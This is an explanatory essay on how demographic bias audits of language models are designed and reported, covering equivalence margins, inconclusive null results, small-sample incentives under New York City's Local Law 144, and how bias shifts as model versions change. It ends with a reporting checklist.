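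DeepSeek has a bias that comparing flip rates would miss. Its flip rates in the two tests were almost identical, but when the sex changed, more than twice as many flips went against women as against men. In the Blind test, equal numbers went in each direction.

Young and Matthews suggest that age contributes to DeepSeek's bias, because the ratio was still 1.25 when they removed the name and sex but kept the age. But both versions of a patient have the same age, so without a name or sex they would again be identical. The ablation compared each stripped prompt with the original case, unlike the Blind test, so subtracting one ratio from the other doesn't isolate the effect of age.

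The audit also produced a misleading null result. When Young and Matthews told Gemini to reason step by step, its flips became evenly balanced between men and women, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to 0.7 points. That would pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin. But the model was giving 93% of patients the most urgent level, and its agreement with human triage had fallen almost to chance level.

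### Pain treatment in 24 configurations

Young and Matthews began their November 2026 audit of pain treatment with four small open-weight models and six cases, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh and a migraine. They had written the cases with the help of a language model. The patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. The prompt either stated this or gave only a name, with two names for each group. They ran the models at temperature 0.7 and compared every patient with a White man, using the same case and seed.

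The second study used 24 configurations of 17 models, some with reasoning on and some with it off. It added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set that Logé, Ross and colleagues published in 2021. A clinician wrote these cases, which cover cancer pain, other acute and chronic pain, and pain after surgery. For each case, the model must decide whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. The original Q-Pain study found significant differences between combinations of race and sex in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models came before the instruction training used for current chatbots, so the result shows that a model can learn such disparities from text, but not that current models have them.

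None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. This result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly half of the comparisons used only the six original cases, where the p-value can't fall below 0.031 whatever the model does. Including those comparisons roughly doubled the total, which made the correction about twice as strict for the Q-Pain results. Judging by the published p-values, the Q-Pain results would not have been significant even without them, but the intervals are a better guide to what the audit ruled out.

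The Q-Pain cases gave 238 comparisons for each outcome. The next table shows how many passed an equivalence test at different margins.

| Outcome | Wider margin | Narrower margin | Margin at which all 238 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating (0 to 10) | 238 at 0.5 points | 237 at 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 at 10 percentage points | 170 at 5 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
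| High dose recommended | 222 at 10 percentage points | 118 at 5 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

The pain ratings are convincing evidence that any average difference on these cases is small. The opioid results are much less convincing. With a margin of 10 points, an auditor could report that 96% of comparisons for opioid offers were equivalent, but with a margin of 5 points, only 71%. A 5-point gap in opioid offers matters more to a patient who needs the drug than a quarter of a point on a rating scale.

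The opioid intervals in the first study were wider still. If each answer counts as one data point, the minimum detectable effects are 4 to 14 points. But the answers came from six cases, and when Young and Matthews counted each case as one data point, the 95% intervals reached −25 and +20 points. More cases would have been affordable, since the commercial services charged $14.68 for all the answers they supplied to the second study.

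### Zero differences that carry no information

Some of the smallest differences in the audit came from models that had little opportunity to treat patients differently. In the pilot, most answers repeated the patient's pain rating, and the measured difference between groups was exactly zero for three of the four models. An equivalence test would have passed those three at any margin. Young and Matthews then replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing.

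The same problem could affect audits built from hospital records, because those records often include the patient's own score. If the 40 MIMIC-IV cases contained such scores, GPT-4 and Gemini may have copied them too.

For each of the six cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave the same rating for every patient and seed, even when it had no rating to copy. On the Q-Pain cases, Llama 3.3 70B offered every patient an opioid. The published minimum detectable effect for that outcome is zero because the answers never varied, not because the audit was perfectly sensitive.

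In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the clinician's reference answer is to offer an opioid at the low dose. This contributes to the ceiling in opioid offers, which affected nine of the 17 configurations tested. It also means the set can't show whether a model withholds opioids when it should, or whether it does so more readily for one group.

Pairing on the seed helps some models much more than others, which also affects how many cases an audit needs. For Ministral 3 14B, a new identity typically changed the answer about a third as often on the same seed as on different seeds. Pairing made almost no difference for 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including GPT-4.1 mini and all those with reasoning on or set to high effort. A sample size based on the benefit in Ministral would be far too small for those configurations.

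Using two names per group also prevented a mistake. Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of that difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other groups averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews didn't test this pattern formally, but if Greg Baker had been the only White male name, they might have reported a small bias in favour of everyone else.

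### The six differences that favoured Black patients

Six differences remained significant when Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven comparisons within each model, prompt type and outcome. All six came from Q-Pain prompts that stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients over White men.

| Configuration | Patient | Outcome | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
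| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Opioid offered | +10.3 points (4.0 to 17.7) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black woman | Opioid offered | +10.0 points (3.3 to 17.3) |
| gpt-oss 120B, low effort | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.16 (0.07 to 0.25) |
| Beam 501B, reasoning on | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |

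The differences in ratings are too small to matter clinically, but the differences in opioid offers are large enough to matter if they are real. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 Black patients in pain would offer opioids to about 100 more of them than if they were White men with the same symptoms. The estimates are probably somewhat high, because they are only just above the 8.7-point difference that this comparison had 80% power to detect. In the prompts that gave only names, the largest difference in DeepSeek's opioid offers with reasoning on was 5 points, for Asian women, and was not significant.

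These results agree in direction with the newsletter's account of *LLM-Guided Pain Management*. They also show that either zero or six differences can survive correction in the same data, depending on how many comparisons the correction covers. The analysis was exploratory, and Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses for the first study after seeing its results. During interim checks, one adjusted p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 only because the software had drawn different random numbers. Young and Matthews then increased the number of random patterns per test from 10,000 to 200,000.

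Configuration affected the recommendations much more than the patient's race or sex did. One configuration recommended the high dose for white men in 6% of answers, and another did so in 93%. When Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B through a commercial service at higher numerical precision, it recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than their local copy did. The serving software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't assume that an audit of one copy of a model applies to another.

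### When zero is the wrong target

All these audits treat equal answers as the ideal, but in medicine a patient's sex or age can change the right answer. A 25-year-old woman with sudden pain in her lower abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. A model that orders a pregnancy test for her but not for a man with the same symptoms is correct, yet an equivalence test centred on zero would count the difference as a disparity.

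Such a test can also pass a dangerous model. Suppose clinicians agree that, in a set of abdominal cases, the share of women rated urgent should be 10 points higher than the share of men. A model rates women urgent only 1 point more often, with a 90% interval from −1 to 3. It passes a test with a 4-point margin around zero, but it is underrating about 9 women in every 100. The auditor should instead test whether the gap, D, is close enough to the justified difference, D₀:

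|D − D₀| < δ

With D₀ at 10 and δ at 4, the whole interval would have to lie between 6 and 14, and this model fails clearly.

Choosing D₀ is harder than choosing a margin, so many auditors avoid it by selecting cases where the attribute shouldn't matter. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese models, used 19 cases whose symptoms had little or no association with the patient's social characteristics. Zero is a reasonable D₀ for those cases, but 19 is a small number, even with 45,600 answers. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 22 cases with sex-linked complaints, such as pregnancy and prostate problems, from its pairs but kept abdominal pain. Among the abdominal pairs, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.4 times as often as it did the man. The risk of ectopic pregnancy would justify rating younger women as more urgent, so comparing the result with zero may understate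 the error.

The chest pain results are more contentious. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in only 10. Coronary disease is less common in women than in men of the same age, but that doesn't justify a lower urgency if missing the disease does women more harm. *EQUITRIAGE* cites evidence that women under 50 who were hospitalised with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die in hospital as men of the same age. The recorded rates of heart disease in women may also be too low if doctors have overlooked cases.

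A model can badly misrepresent how common a disease is. When researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients with heart failure, 90% were men, compared with about half of real patients, according to *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*. An auditor therefore needs an outside source, such as a clinical guideline, before accepting a difference between demographic groups as justified.

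Race is seldom a good reason for different treatment once the case includes the relevant facts. If a patient's record lists sickle cell disease, knowing her race doesn't help the doctor judge whether she has it. Medical standards also change. Doctors in the United States used to adjust estimates of kidney function for Black patients, but since 2021 specialists have recommended an equation that uses age and sex but not race. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, reviewers flagged a model's estimates of kidney function as both inaccurate and racially biased. A response to another question suggested that people of African descent may respond differently to opioids for genetic reasons. A plausible explanation like this doesn't justify different treatment, because ancestry is a poor guide to any one patient's genes.

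Some of the labels that Omar and colleagues used also carry practical information. A homeless patient may need a different discharge plan, but a high income is not a medical reason for a scan. An auditor can therefore compare the difference in discharge plans with the difference that housing status justifies, and the difference in scan recommendations with zero.

An audit can also compare the model's answers with what happened to patients. Young and Matthews checked whether men and women assigned the same urgency level were equally likely to be admitted to hospital. The largest difference for DeepSeek was only 1.3 points, despite its bias against women in the matched pairs. However, their description suggests they counted each patient twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with the same hospital outcome both times. DeepSeek gave both versions the same level in 88% of pairs, so the two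 groups at each level would be mostly the same people, and their admission rates could hardly differ. A useful check would compare real women with real men and allow for the possibility that doctors' biases affected who was admitted.

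## Reporting a null result without claiming fairness

A null result often becomes more reassuring each time someone repeats it. The 2024 opioid audit by Young, Enichen and colleagues could easily have missed an 11-point racial gap. Yet its abstract reported that race had no influence, and the press release's headline was "No Racial or Sex Differences". A manager who read only the headline could not know how large a gap the audit might have missed.

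The invented audit with 100 pairs could be reported the same way. The third row below might appear in a paper, and the fourth in a system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model.

| Where the result appears | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Full results | "White-named applicants shortlisted 4 points more often (95% interval −2 to 10)" | Nothing |
| Summary of results | "No significant difference (p = 0.34)" | The estimate and its interval |
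| Abstract | "Names did not affect decisions" | The chance that the audit missed a gap |
| Press release or system card | "The model shows no racial bias" | The task, the prompt and the names |
| Compliance file | "Fairness audit: passed" | The date, the model version and the standard it had to meet |

The second version is true but incomplete. The data don't support any of the last three.

### How common the error is

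In *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (2019), a *Nature* comment with more than 800 signatories, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane cite a tally of 791 articles from five journals, about half of which treated a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. When they invited other researchers to sign, in *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), they described their target as "so-called 'proofs of the null'".

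Those articles come from other sciences, so the rate among audits of language models could be higher or lower. Two of the six audits compared earlier (of hiring, lending and other decisions) drew conclusions too strong for their null results, but six audits are too few to estimate a rate.

Singh offers a method for counting such claims properly, although his audit concerns accuracy rather than demographics. Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run, then often report that the compressed model performs as well as the original. Like "no difference between groups", this is a claim that a difference is negligible. Singh collected 17 of these claims from research papers, model cards and software documentation, and excluded one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in its source.

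None of the other 16 sources had set a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number, but it was the result they had measured. None of the 16 released the individual answers needed to check the claim. Some developers never put the claim into words. Six model cards from one publisher relied on the same kind of evidence, but three stated the claim in a sentence, two showed two scores side by side, and one gave only a table cell.

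Singh then checked whether each evaluation was large enough to support its claim. He applied a margin of 2 percentage points to all of them, estimated how often a compressed model and its original disagree, and calculated how many questions an equivalence test would need. Five claims came with too little information to assess. Of the other 11, only one had an evaluation that was too small. It came from a paper on a compression method called GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. With a slightly lower disagreement rate, 1,838 would have been enough. Correcting the multiplier in Singh's formula raises every requirement by 39%, to about 2,780 for GPTQ, so some of the ten evaluations that passed may also be too small.

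The count also depended on the margin. Singh published a count of four, using each source's largest reported difference as its margin. He withdrew it ten days later because those differences were results that nobody had chosen as limits.

The same method would work for demographic audits. A reviewer could collect every claim of "no bias" from a fixed set of papers and system cards, apply the same margin to each, and label a claim *underpowered for its own assertion* if the sample was too small to support it. With a margin of 5 points and 10% of pairs discordant, an equivalence test needs about 340 independent pairs. The opioid audit had 80 pairs per racial comparison, from 40 cases, so its abstract would get the label. Race may still have made no difference to those models, since the label describes only the evidence. Where an audit publishes an interval, the reviewer should use that instead,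 because it shows which differences the data ruled out.

Inconclusive results may be more common than findings of either a difference or equivalence. Of the 1,707 comparisons Singh used to estimate disagreement, 71% neither revealed a difference nor supported equivalence within 2 points.

### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate how often the tool selects applicants of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest rate to get an *impact ratio*. The employer must publish the ratios and the number of applicants in each group.

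The rule for bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum sample size and doesn't require confidence intervals. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection writes in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that it "has not set a specific requirement for statistical significance". It adds that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. A tool therefore can't pass or fail an audit under Local Law 144.

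The department's worked examples show why the missing intervals matter. In the first, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.96. That range includes ratios well below four-fifths and excludes 1, the ratio for equal selection rates. The tool also selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79 against the highest group. Selecting one more would have raised that ratio to 0.90.

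The second example has only 168 applicants in 14 groups, including two groups of four people. Three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, a rate of 75% with a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. In a pool this small, even a tool that scored people at random would almost always produce at least one ratio below four-fifths, because the auditor compares every group with whichever group happened to do best. A small sample can therefore make a fair tool look biased under this rule, as well as hide real bias.

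Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This threshold is based on a group's share of applicants, although precision depends on the number of people in the group. In a pool of 168, a group of four is 2.4% of the total, so the auditor has to report its ratio even though it is almost meaningless. In a pool of 100,000, she could leave out a group of 1,900, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of only about 1 percentage point.

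The department hasn't defined a "statistically significant bias audit", but an employer with too little data for one may use test data instead. The department requires only an explanation of where the test data came from, so a counterfactual audit could apparently qualify, however few résumés it used.

### How vendors describe the results

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below four-fifths. The descriptions of the audit results were often more favourable than the data justified.

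One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". As far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group, so a reader can't calculate an interval for any of its ratios. The required calculations cover only sex and race, so even with perfect data they couldn't support a claim about "any biases".

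Another audit used only test data but marked every result for a tool in green, meaning "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some with demographic data missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

Some of the test data had little or no connection with the tools, and at least one audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on race, so with enough of them every ratio approaches 1, whatever the real tool does.

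Missing data can also undermine a reassuring ratio. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each group's selection rate by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The city's first example has 250 unknown applicants. If all of them were Black, the ratio, given as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Under the same assumption, 70% of ratios across the published audits could fall below four-fifths. This assumption is extreme, and the share drops to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones.

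Journalists also simplified the law. It requires companies to publish some ratios, but early coverage quoted by Gerchick and colleagues said companies had to prove that their software "is free from racial and gender bias".

Some developers and researchers report null results more carefully. Anterior called its result on race inconclusive even though the interval fell within its margin, and Young and Matthews published the wide interval for their first null result on opioids.

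### Who gains from a small audit

If a model passes whenever an audit finds no disparity, its vendor has a reason to pay for a small audit. The next table compares two rules, assuming that 10% of pairs are discordant. The middle column applies to a model that shortlists Black-named applicants 4 percentage points less often, and the last column to a model with no gap.

| Matched pairs | Biased model gets "no significant difference" | Fair model passes an equivalence test with a 2-point margin |
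|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | Almost never |
| 480 | 20% | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 2% | 28% |
| 2,140 | Under 0.1% | 80% |

The vendor of a biased model does best under the significance test with 100 pairs, because a small sample is less likely to detect the bias. A small audit helps neither vendor under the equivalence test, which the vendor of a fair model needs about 2,000 pairs to pass.

A vendor can also repeat an audit until it gets a result it likes. If the vendor of the biased model ran three separate audits of 480 pairs each, it would have about a 49% chance of getting at least one non-significant result to publish. Gerchick and colleagues use the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing data or models that give a misleadingly good result.

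Local Law 144 creates a different incentive, because a published ratio below four-fifths could help someone sue the employer. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers who checked 267 employers found only 14 audit reports. They reasoned that employers were more likely to publish favourable audits, since a lawyer might advise that "non-compliance with LL 144 is less risky" than publishing evidence of discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues recount that 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports examined for *Null Compliance* (2024) were above four-fifths. If employers did withhold unfavourable audits, that figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

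Enforcement may become stricter. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the state called the city's enforcement "ineffective". In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would probably make more audits public, but they could still be as small as those in the city's examples.

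### What a stricter rule would cost

An equivalence rule would require a company to show that any gap is within a set margin. Small employers could rarely do this with their own applicants. If a tool selects both groups at the same 50% rate, an employer needs about 250 applicants per group to have an 80% chance of showing that one group's rate is above four-fifths of the other's. If both rates are 10%, the employer needs about 2,300 per group. Most small firms would end up with Huang and Hooker's third verdict, "insufficient information".

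A counterfactual audit is more feasible. With a 2-point margin, it takes 2,140 pairs, or 4,280 model calls. The calls are cheap, but writing 2,140 different résumés at ten minutes each would take one person about nine weeks. A 5-point margin would cut the work to about a week and a half, but the firm could then pass with a gap more than twice as large.

Employers could share the cost of a large audit. New York City already lets them pool their records if they use the same tool. A regulator could also make the vendor responsible for the large audit and ask each employer to check only its own prompt and settings. The city's guidance currently makes employers, not vendors, responsible for ensuring that an audit takes place. A shared audit would still cover only the model version and prompts that the auditors tested.

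### The same model name a year later

Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on an audit for a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether a result holds that long. Language models acting as venture capital investors read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins, and each name appeared with elite and non-elite universities in three countries. Facchini ran every combination 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per model and pitch.

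The audits, run in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, made 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers. Of the four models from the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini requested the same dated version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and used identical prompts.

The pattern of bias had changed. In 2025 the model gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than those with White American names, but in 2026 the difference was zero. The premium for an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A joint test of all nine contrasts gave a p-value of 0.005.

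The evidence for any one of those changes is weaker. When Facchini allowed for the small number of names, no single contrast had changed significantly after correction. The joint p-value may also be too small, because it relies on ordinary clustered standard errors with only 36 clusters, while the tests of single contrasts used a bootstrap designed for small numbers of clusters. It is also unclear how much the model varies from one run to the next, because Facchini repeated the 2026 audit only once, five weeks later. The French contrast moved about four times as far over the year as over those five weeks, while the contrast between women and men moved about equally far over both periods.

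Facchini also used equivalence tests to check which contrasts had stayed nearly the same over the year, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly €7,000 per investment. Because these tests assess the change in a contrast, not the gap between groups, a contrast could pass while the model remained just as biased as before.

| Contrast | Change over the year (standard deviations) | Equivalent within 0.20? |
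|---|---|---|
| Elite university | −0.10 | Yes |
| Female founder | +0.05 | Yes |
| Latinx name | −0.10 | Yes |
| Roma name | −0.07 | Yes |
| British university | +0.11 | Yes |
| French name | −0.30 | No |
| Han Chinese name | −0.15 | No |
| Kurdish name | −0.11 | No |
| Chinese university | +0.15 | No |

None of the nine contrasts passed with a margin of 0.10, and Facchini had not planned these tests in advance. The five passes also match the intervals that treat every answer as independent. Based on the p-values that account for the small number of names, only the female-founder contrast and, narrowly, the elite-university contrast would still pass. The audit therefore gives good evidence of stability for at most two contrasts, and "no significant change" would be a misleading summary of the other seven.

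Facchini words most of the null results carefully, writing that without an equivalence test, an undetected difference is "a lack of evidence and not evidence of stability". But Facchini also claims in the abstract that "the bias does not depend on the industry of the startup". The premium for an elite university was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, but its size differed significantly between pitches in every model. In the models where it was positive for every pitch, the largest premium was up to 2.7 times the smallest. The pitches ran in a fixed order, so some of that variation may come from when the calls were made. Facchini could accurately have claimed only that the direction of the bias was nearly always the same.

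### Why a result needs a date and a version

Some models changed much faster. Between September and October 2026, the elite-university premium in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations under the same model name, and the change remained significant after correction. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a company that kept using the old name would have had an audit of a model it no longer used. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, which is less than the year for which New York accepts an audit.

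Replacing a model can also move a bias to a different outcome. Among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more than other founders, and its newer model gave them €9,403 more. But the gap between the two groups in the share who received any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

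Auditors should record the dates of their calls, the model name they requested and the version the provider's server reported. Facchini's client didn't save the reported version in 2025, which is one reason the cause of the change in GPT-4.1 remains unknown. The deploying company should repeat the audit when the year is up, and also whenever the provider announces a replacement, redirects the model name or reports a different version.

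### A reporting checklist

Singh proposes five requirements for any claim that two models are equivalent: an equivalence margin, a paired test against that margin, both the rate of disagreement and the net difference, both the required and the actual sample size, and the individual answers. A demographic audit needs a few more.

1. Give the dates, the model name requested, the version returned, the temperature and the full prompt.
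2. Give the numbers of cases, names, wordings and draws, and state which of them the standard errors allow for.
3. For each contrast, report how many discordant pairs favoured each group.
4. Report every estimate with its interval, including the non-significant ones.
5. State the margin, the reason for it, who chose it and when.
6. Call each result equivalent, larger than the margin or inconclusive, and give the achieved bound.
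7. List every comparison and every earlier run, including those left out of the main results.
8. Report the checks for ceiling effects, copied answers and unrecognised names, and how often the model changed its answer to an identical prompt.
9. Count missing answers and unknown group memberships, and show how far they could move the result.
10. Publish the individual answers, with personal details removed if the cases came from real people.
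11. Put the interval and the scope in the abstract, the press release and the system card, as well as in the full results.

The last item matters most to people who will never open the full results. One sentence has room for everything they need. For a bounded null, an auditor could write:

> We tested version 2026-09-01 of the model on 2–4 November 2026. It shortlisted White-named applicants 0.3 percentage points more often than Black-named applicants on the same 2,400 résumés (90% interval −0.8 to 1.4). The interval is within the 2-point margin we set in October for this prompt and these types of job.

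For an inconclusive result:

> On 2 November 2026, we tested version 2026-09-01 of the model on 100 résumés, using White and Black names on the same résumés. The model shortlisted White-named applicants 4 percentage points more often than Black-named applicants (90% interval −1 to 9). We cannot tell whether the gap is within our 2-point margin, so this audit is not evidence that the model treats the two groups alike.
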